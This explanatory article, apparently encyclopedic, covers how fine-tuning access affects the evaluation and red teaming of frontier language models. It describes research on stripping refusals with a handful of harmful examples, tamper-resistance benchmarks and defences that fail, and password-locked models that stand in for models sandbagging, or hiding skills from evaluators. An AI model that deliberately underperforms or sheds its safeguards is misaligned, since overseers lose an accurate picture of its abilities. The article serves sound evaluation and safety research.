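# Fine-tuning access in the evaluation and red teaming of frontier AI models

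## Fine-tuning, and why a tested model can differ from the one in use

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model, usually on far less data than the original training used. Companies fine-tune a general model to follow instructions, work in a field such as medicine or law, and decline harmful requests. Other people can use fine-tuning to undo those refusals or to strengthen an ability that the company never measured. This matters for evaluation, which tests what a model can do and what harm it might assist, and for red teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable of their time. A test result describes one version of a model, and anyone with fine-tuning access can make another.

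### How training shapes a model

A language model takes in text and computes which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Its weights are the numbers that govern this computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the simple processing units of a neural network. During pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but mostly just continues the text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

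Fine-tuning turns a base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. One example might pair a faulty program with its repaired version. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model assigns to each token of the repair. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. With a base-2 logarithm, the error is in bits, so a correct token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit of error, and one with a probability of 1/32 adds 5.

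Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score the model's attempts, but no example answers. The model writes several repairs and a computer runs each against a set of checks. Training then strengthens the behaviour that produced the repairs that passed, so it can't work if no attempt ever passes.

Refusal training uses these same two tools to teach a model to decline harmful requests, either by using refusals as the example answers or by giving refusals higher scores. This changes how the model responds but does not necessarily remove the underlying knowledge. A version without refusal training, or with its effect removed, is called a helpful-only model.

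Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so many people train a small add-on instead. The standard method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. If *W* is one of these and *x* is the input to it, the original output is *Wx*. The method freezes *W* and adds two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the output becomes

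*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*.

Training changes only *A* and *B*. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while an adapter with a 4 by 1,000 *A* and a 1,000 by 4 *B* has 8,000. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, explains that *B* usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first; after training, one can add *BA* into *W*, and the altered model then needs no more computation to run than the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports cutting the number of trained values 10,000-fold and the memory needed threefold. On the four models tested in that paper, quality matched or beat that of full fine-tuning. People who could never afford pre-training can therefore fine-tune a model.

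### What a rise in score can mean

As a harmless example, suppose a team asks a model to repair 100 short programs, each containing one error. The model repairs 20. After the team fine-tunes it on a separate set of faulty programs, it repairs 70 of the original 100. Three quite different changes could explain the gain.

Perhaps the model had been refusing. Many of the programs contain the command "kill", which stops a running process, and over-broad refusal training had taught the model to decline anything containing that word. In that case, the model already had the skill, and fine-tuning stopped it from refusing. Anyone who read its earlier answers would have seen the refusals.

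The model may instead have attempted every program and done badly for some other reason, such as describing the error in a paragraph when the checks expected corrected code, or copying the careless style of the code it was given. In that case, fine-tuning on a few examples brings out a skill the model had already learned in pre-training. This kind of work is called elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task.

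It is also possible that the model learned something new during fine-tuning. If the programs were in a company's private language that appeared nowhere in pre-training, no prompt would have produced the repairs unless it included the language's manual. The model would have learned the language's rules from the training examples, and those rules would now be stored in its weights.

Refusals are usually easy to count, but it is harder to tell whether fine-tuning elicited a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is hard since a model with a dormant skill and a model without the skill can get the same score before training. A dormant skill may take very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources can reach it. A missing skill has to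 be learned from the training data, so the barrier is higher and easier to predict.

Their proposal is to measure how much usable information the model takes up during training. Go through the training examples in order, and for each one record the model's error in bits just before it trains on that example. Subtract the error that the finished model makes on average on fresh examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length:

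EDL = Σ [error on example *i* before training on it − average test error of the finished model].

In an invented example, two models are trained to name the faulty line in 32-line programs. Both start with a loss of 5 bits per program, no better than guessing, and end at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. The first model drops to 1 bit straight after the first example, so its EDL is 4 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, averaging about 2 bits above its final loss, so its EDL is about 2,000 bits. Although their scores before and after training are identical, the difference in EDL suggests that training elicited an ability the first model already had and taught the second a new one.

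Donoway and colleagues work mainly with proofs and toy models. The experimental support comes from *Bits That Count*, which reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from a single example. This held across several model families and across tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 weights take up 200 bytes, roughly two lines of text. That seems too little to hold a new skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

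In practice, though, gains from fine-tuning often mix abilities the model already had with ones it learned, and the two can't always be clearly separated. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) note in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it is not necessarily clear whether it reveals a hidden ability or restores a lost one. Calculating EDL also requires the error on each example during training, so an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot calculate it.

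### Capability and propensity

The code example also mixes two properties that evaluators try to keep apart: capabilities, which are what a model can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do. Skill at repairing code is a capability, and declining requests that contain the word "kill" is a propensity. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes capabilities as skills, as opposed to propensities, but says it has no precise way to separate the two. The distinction nonetheless appears in regulation. According to the law firm BCLP, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists both capabilities (such as offensive cyber skills) and propensities (such as lawlessness or unreliable performance) among the sources of systemic risk.

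A single score can hide which of the two is at work. It is the product of two shares:

score = share of tasks attempted × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model attempted only 25 of the 100 programs and repaired 20 of those. Its score was 20%, but it succeeded in 80% of its attempts. The fine-tuned model could have scored 70% rather than 80% because the programs it used to decline were harder. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues more generally that tests of propensity often confuse it with capability, or with refusal, when the situations they present vary in difficulty.

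Some properties of a model are easier to change than others, which matters when assessing danger. A high refusal rate is a safeguard as long as the model in use is the one that was tested, but refusal is a propensity that further training can change. The refusal scores of an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss therefore apply to the published copy, and fine-tuned versions may behave differently.

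### Why prompts give only a lower bound

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself, so it could ask the model to translate like a professional but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A good score therefore proves that the model has the capability, but a bad score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

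Searching through them all is hopeless. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, observe that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the count is 10 to the power of 100. The worst behaviour that testers find with prompts is therefore a lower bound on the worst behaviour the model could produce, and fine-tuning stretches the range further:

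best score found with the prompts tried ≤ best score with any prompt ≤ best score with any prompt and any further training.

The definition of "possesses" extends only to the middle term. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit and that users with the weights or fine-tuning access could exploit. For a model whose weights are public, the right-hand term is the relevant one.

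*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have in many cases drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Redwood Research lists several reasons why a model might do worse under prompting than it could. It may remain averse to harmful tasks even after helpful-only training. It may imitate how a person would answer when another approach would work better. Or it may "sandbag", meaning strategically underperform to look safer. Prompting a helpful-only model deals with much of the aversion to harm. Training the model on the task being tested goes further, because the training works against poor performance on its examples.

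A fine-tuned score is still only a lower bound on a model's capability, because better data or a longer training run might have raised it. Redwood Research wants capability evaluations to provide an upper bound, a score that the model will not exceed in a given deployment. To infer an upper bound from a test, evaluators must also argue that the testers were at least as skilled and well equipped as the people they stand in for. If the deployment does not change, this means comparing the two groups' labour and skill. The comparison is much harder when the weights are published, because methods keep improving after the release, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

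### Who can fine-tune a model

The tested model and the model in use can differ even when the developer has no bad intentions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often continue fine-tuning a system after deployment to fix problems and keep it current. Test results from before such an update may not hold after it.

People outside the developer can also fine-tune an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model as one whose parameters (the weights) anyone can download. A developer can open a closed model later, but it cannot take back weights that people have already copied, or see what users do with them. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse at the frontier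 comes mostly from well-resourced actors. That barrier protects less than it seems to, however, because one group can fine-tune a model and pass the altered version on to many others.

A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and the public uses the model through a service. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through that service, using the customer's training data and the developer's computers. How much power this gives customers depends on what the service allows. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, distinguish supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with RL, and fine-tuning with a custom loss, where the user decides what counts as an error. The developer can in principle inspect the data and the result, which nobody can do for a downloaded model. Someone who steals a closed model's weights escapes that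 inspection and has the same access as someone who downloads an open model. Che and colleagues accordingly treat open models, models with a fine-tuning service and leaked models as one category of threat.

Fine-tuning access matters to evaluators and red teams because an adversary who has it can train the model to behave in ways that prompting does not reveal. Testers also need this access themselves, since training the model is often the most direct way to find out whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or has one that the test did not bring out.

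Developers have not always followed this reasoning, even where it looks obvious. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported red teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight releases, did not include attacks that alter the model itself. Outside evaluators of closed models often cannot run such attacks. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), companies often restrict them to sending queries and reading the outputs, while fine-tuning requires the deepest level of access the paper defines. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, cases in which an evaluation misses a dangerous capability that exists. They also note that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model learns security-critical information about its harmful capabilities and how to get past its safeguards,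 which would help an attacker if it leaked. Bucknall and Trager had already recommended in 2023 that developers offer sufficiently trusted researchers at least supervised fine-tuning, through a dedicated research service.

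## Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Refusals are among the easiest things to change about a model. Refusal training teaches a model the narrow habit of opening its response by declining when a request looks harmful. The model's underlying knowledge usually survives that training, so someone who wants to remove the refusals doesn't need to teach it biology or programming. Experiments since 2023 have found that breaking the habit takes very little fine-tuning.

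### Ten examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5.

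Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. Ten examples raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to 80%. The training examples did not overlap with the test, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general rather than just memorising answers. This happened even though their developers had used thousands or even millions of data points to make them safe.

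### Why so little training is enough

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest nearly as it was, which they call shallow safety alignment.

Their simplest evidence comes from base models, which have had no refusal training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made each response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma-7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text how a sentence that starts with an apology usually continues. Refusal training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. The refusal-trained Llama opened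 with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

To find out whether real refusal training takes this shortcut, the researchers followed a harmful answer token by token and compared the predictions of the base model with those of the refusal-trained one. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the refusal-trained model gives each possible next token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the base model gives it *q*(*t*), then in bits

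KL = Σ *p*(*t*) × log₂ [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)].

Suppose the base model is equally likely to open with a refusal or with help, while the trained model opens with a refusal 99% of the time. The divergence at that position is about 0.92 bits. If the two models agree on every later word once an answer has begun, the divergence at those later positions is zero. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence in both Llama and Gemma was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

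The training methods encourage this. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In RL, the model is scored on its own attempts, so once nearly all of them open with a refusal, very few harmful continuations are left to penalise.

Harmful fine-tuning undoes refusal training in the same place, at the start of the response, because training changes a model most where its error is largest. If a refusal-trained model gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 1/1,024, that word adds 10 bits of error, while a later word with a probability of 1/2 adds only 1. Qi and colleagues measured this imbalance while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps (adjustments of the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

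Later research has examined how refusals work inside the models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and another that attributed over 90% of the causal effect to as few as 5% of neurons. It also cites evidence that models recognise harm and carry out a refusal through separable mechanisms. A fine-tuned model may therefore still recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that even harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that routes harmful requests to a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to restore.

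*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow alignment to models' tendency to keep each new token consistent with what they have already written, and suggests that this tendency creates weaknesses beyond the first few tokens. That would limit Qi and colleagues' 2024 remedy of training models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, although this training often made models more robust to common attacks. Qi and colleagues also reduced the damage from fine-tuning by penalising large changes to the first tokens. A developer can apply this penalty on its own fine-tuning service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

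### Losing refusals by accident

The 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues also tested the kind of fine-tuning an ordinary customer might do. The researchers fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own standing instructions to the model. Llama's rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Refusals weakened consistently more in some categories, such as malware and fraud, than in others, so the average harmfulness rate can hide a serious loss of refusals in a particular category.

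Later studies found the same problem with narrower training data and other kinds of model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school-level maths problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning audio models on harmless audio raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as high as 87%. The researchers selected that audio with a proximity filter, so a typical harmless collection might do less damage.

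Nobody has settled on one cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several candidates besides shallow alignment. Refusals may depend on a small share of the weights, which new training easily disturbs. The model may revert towards its pre-trained behaviour, because pre-training involved far more data than refusal training did. The new examples may also resemble those used in refusal training and override their effect. It probably also matters that collections of helpful answers contain few refusals, so almost every example trains the model to begin by complying.

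Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data helps, but in the 2023 tests it did not restore the original level of safety. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, the best mixture lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. A school that fine-tunes a model into a tutor therefore has to test its refusals again, even if the original model passed every test.

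### TamperBench

One failed fine-tuning attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because the attack may have been badly tuned. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for the best version of each attack. The benchmark covers tampering, meaning any change to a model's weights or internal activations (the numbers it computes while running).

They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Each model faced nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless data, to represent accidental tampering. Three used openly harmful data: one adjusted all the weights, one trained a low-rank adapter, and one worked across languages. Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with prompting tricks that get around refusals. The ninth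 disturbed the model's activations without changing its weights.

For every pairing of model and attack, an automated search ran 40 trials with different training settings, which comes to 7,560 trials. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored the responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They then took each model's worst case:

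worst case = highest StrongREJECT score in any trial where MMLU-Pro after tampering ≥ 0.9 × MMLU-Pro before.

A model that began with 50% on MMLU-Pro thus had to keep at least 45% for the trial to count.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, these scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when all the weights were trained and 0.81 with an adapter, so an attacker would gain little from the more elaborate method. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by much less. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

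The worst-case scores don't all represent the same loss of safety. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had less safety to lose. Refusal training also had no consistent effect on resistance to tampering. After tampering, post-trained models in the Qwen3 family were less harmful than their base versions, while those in the Llama 3 family were more harmful. Hossain and colleagues found that the Llama models refused about as often as their base versions after tampering but wrote better answers.

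The 10% limit on lost ability matters because harmful fine-tuning can severely damage a model. When the researchers removed the limit and optimized only for StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with every request and still be useless to an attacker. A search without the limit would select such models and overstate the danger.

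MMLU-Pro is a reasonable but incomplete check. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, its scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction-following also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. But a model could keep its MMLU-Pro score and lose some other skill. The models were also small by frontier standards. In a shorter trial of harmful adapter training on two larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-weight counterparts, so size alone offered no protection there.

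### Defences that try to make refusals last

Researchers have proposed many ways to make refusals survive further training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen of them into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, for example by training it to refuse while perturbing its weights or activations. Self-destruction lets the model learn harmful behaviour but makes its general ability collapse in the process, so the attacker gets a model that complies but can do little else.

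Several methods in both groups simulate an attack during training. If θ stands for the weights and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack, the defender minimises

ordinary loss(θ) + λ × penalty(θ′).

The ordinary loss keeps the released model safe and useful, and λ sets the weight of the defence. An anchoring method penalises θ′ for making progress towards harmful answers, while a self-destruction method penalises it for remaining good at harmless tasks. With either method, the defender must choose the length and form of the simulated attack before the release, but the real attacker chooses afterwards and can train for longer.

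Defences tend to look stronger in their developers' tests than in other people's. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a well-known defence that uses simulated attacks during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the TAR paper, describes 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, which last 500 steps by default. It concludes that progress on tamper resistance is possible, but acknowledges that protection is uneven against adapter-style training and some settings absent from the simulated attacks.

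*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares such claims across the field. Researchers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps. One step usually uses several examples, so the two figures can't be compared directly. At eight examples per step, 400 steps would cover 3,200 examples, which is within the lower end of the researchers' claims but far short of tens of thousands. Even the larger claimed resistance might give little protection in practice, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to the paper.

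Much of the gap comes from testing a defence against a fixed attack. Zloczower and colleagues describe earlier work in which changing the random seed, the data or the prompt format overturned favourable findings about the defences TAR and RepNoise. Their own experiment changed only the length of training. They applied each of six defences separately to four open-weight models and attacked every combination at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. Each of the 72 runs made three passes through the same data. All 72 models were more harmful afterwards, with an average rise of 0.372 on StrongREJECT.

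However, the smallest rise in harmfulness score was only 0.022, so the models that became "more harmful than at release" did so to very different degrees. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. Other cases make sense only if we consider the harmfulness score together with general ability, measured here as average accuracy on four standard tests.

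| Defence and model, at the highest learning rate | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine, an anchoring method, succeeded outright, making the model both more harmful and more able. CTRAP, a self-destruction method, imposed a modest penalty. VAA made the attack on Qwen3 largely self-defeating and kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout. But the defended Zephyr was already much weaker at release than the undefended version, which scored 0.664 for general ability. Each combination was run only once per learning rate, always with the same harmful data, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold against a longer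 or different attack.

Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45%. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format. They also built seven defences into each of three models. On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level.

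They then showed that a defence that works against a weak attack can fail against a stronger one. Booster, with its settings tuned against a deliberately weak attack, cut Qwen3-8B's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength adapter training, every version they tried, tuned or not, still reached at least 0.82. Such a defence might well reduce accidental damage, but it does not stop a determined attacker. Data filtering and unlearning aim to remove hazardous knowledge from the model instead of making it refuse to share that knowledge.

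### Whether larger models become more dangerous

If refusals come off this easily, the danger depends on what the model can do without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure this at the research organisation FAR.AI. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

compliance with dangerous requests × accuracy on related knowledge questions.

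The safety gap is the difference in the product of a model's compliance and accuracy before and after someone removes its safeguards. Compliance was measured by asking the model open-ended dangerous questions and having StrongREJECT judge the responses. Accuracy was measured on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are not themselves dangerous. The model's answer was taken to be the option it rated most probable, so a refusal could not hide its knowledge.

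Researchers tested Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed safeguards by fine-tuning and, on all but the largest model, by refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress an internal signal associated with refusing. In the biology tests on Llama, most original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while models with their safeguards removed complied with as many as 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which rose with model size from around 55% for the smallest model to around 85% for the largest.

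The gap therefore widened with model size. For example, if compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, the small model's product would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52 and the large model's from about 0.04 to 0.81. The two look almost equally safe with their refusals intact, so tests of the original models would miss most of the difference. Dombrowski and colleagues found much the same in practice, except that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied unusually often even before they altered it. The pattern also appeared in the Qwen models.

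The trend is more reliable than the absolute values. With four options per question, guessing alone gives 25% accuracy, so a model that guessed every answer and complied 95% of the time would have a "dangerous capability" of 0.24. Correcting for guesses lowers the small model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the large one's from 85% to 80%, which makes the effect of size look stronger. However, compliance and accuracy are measured on different sets of questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their product would overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at their harmless substitutes.

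### Compliance is not capability

Most of these experiments arguably show only that models agree to help, which is different from helping well. The damaged Qwen3-8B is one example of the difference, and there is another in the safety gap study. Fine-tuned Llama models kept their multiple-choice accuracy, but their open-ended answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower, so picking the right option evidently does not guarantee a good written answer. StrongREJECT can't establish that a model helps well either, because it rewards answers for being specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both.

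The loss was smaller in the larger Llama models, however, and refusal ablation caused almost none. Research on jailbreaks, which get around refusals by prompting alone, also suggests that the loss can be avoided. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks made models much less capable, while the best reduced capability little or not at all. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the loss was smaller in more capable models, although it tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Neither result proves that fine-tuning preserves capability, since fine-tuning changes the weights and jailbreaks do not.

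To answer the objection, evaluators have to measure willingness and skill on the same fine-tuned copy of the model, because the training that removes the most refusals may also do the most damage. The skill test should use tasks from the relevant field with checkable answers, including written and multi-step work as well as multiple choice. *The Jailbreak Tax* describes a way to measure skill without asking for anything dangerous. Evaluators can take harmless problems with known answers, make them look harmful, and compare the model's accuracy before and after the bypass. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the altered model has lost a quarter of its original performance.

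If a model loses much of its capability when its refusals are removed, the cause could be the attack itself or the attacker's lack of skill. Evaluators can find out only by trying other ways of removing the refusals, as TamperBench does in its 40 trials, and keeping the most capable model that still complies with harmful requests.

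## Bringing out abilities that prompting misses

A model that has stopped refusing may still perform far below its ability, for example by answering hastily when a problem needs careful working. Fine-tuning on a few good examples can bring out that ability without anyone having to find the right prompt.

It is hard to prove that this has happened in an ordinary model, because nobody knows its full ability. Suppose the best prompt solves 30 of 100 problems and fine-tuning raises the score to 60. The model may have been able to solve 60 all along, or even 90, in which case the training missed a third of its ability. Or it may have been able to solve only 30 and learned to solve the other 30 from the training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues note that researchers know of only a few natural cases. In one they cite, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

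### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid a skill in models so that they knew how much there was to find. They trained the models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and checked how close their scores came to the ceiling, which was the score with the password.

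Building such a model takes a strong model and a weak one. The strong model had about 7 billion weights and usually some extra training on the task, which made the hidden skill as large as possible. The weak model was much worse at the task, and the researchers trained it to imitate the strong model's answers so that it would at least make a real attempt. Both models answered the same problems, and their answers formed the training set for the lock:

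training set = {(*x*, weak answer to *x*)} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, strong answer to *x*)}.

Here *x* is a problem, each pair joins a prompt to the answer the model should learn, and ∪ combines the two sets. The first set teaches the model to answer a plain problem badly. The second teaches it to answer the same problem well when the password appears before and after it. Because both sets use the same problems, the model can only use the password to determine which answer to give. Most prompts in the first set contained a wrong password, so the model learned to respond to the correct password rather than to any odd sentence.

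The definitions of possessing and exhibiting a capability fit this design closely. A locked model possesses the skill, because a prompt exists that brings it out and the password itself gives no help with the problem. It does not exhibit the skill to anyone without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues call such a capability hidden. An outside auditor sees a weak model, although the researcher who set the lock can measure the skill at any time.

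The researchers locked models on four main tasks, including MMLU, which tests knowledge in many subjects, and code critique, which involves explaining why a faulty program is wrong.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Result of training on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Near the ceiling after very few |
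| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Near the ceiling after very few |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Large gain after very few, but well short of the ceiling |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Near the ceiling after a few hundred |

### What fine-tuning recovered

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU probably needed more demonstrations because its answers are short. A choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits of information, far less than a whole program or proof, and a model can easily memorise it without learning anything general.

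The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, which is mediocre at these tasks, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own full ability, and adding more of these answers didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so the result may have reflected the older model's limits. Even good demonstrations may not bring out a model's full ability if it can't imitate them well, which probably explains the remaining gap in code critiques.

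Training a locked model on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored its performance in the others. On MMLU, training on one subject usually worked about as well as training on all of them, though the effect varied by subject. The researchers also locked one model on both code and mathematics, and training it on either task improved its performance on the other. Training on one area still unlocked others to some extent when each had its own password, although those locks worked less well to begin with.

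RL is an alternative when good demonstrations are not available but a computer or a person can recognise a good answer. The simplest method in the paper had the locked model write many answers, trained it on the best ones, and repeated the cycle. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. It did much worse on mathematics, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B solves so few of those problems that there are hardly any correct answers to train on. RL failed entirely on models locked to produce random tokens. A little supervised fine-tuning on mediocre answers before RL often led to high scores in fewer steps.

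One objection is that a lock added by fine-tuning is easy to remove with more fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers trained tiny models of 18 million weights to apply simple functions to numbers, and locked some of them from the start of training. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, but that was still a small number. Replacing the password with a broader difference between prompts also had little effect. A model that solved problems well in English and badly in Spanish was as easy to unlock as the others.

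These tests still favour fine-tuning in one respect. The locked model was recently trained to give strong answers to exactly these problems, so the skill is unusually easy to bring out. A skill learned incidentally during pre-training might take far more examples. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results more informative about deliberately hidden skills than about ordinary failures of elicitation.

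### Later tests on locked models

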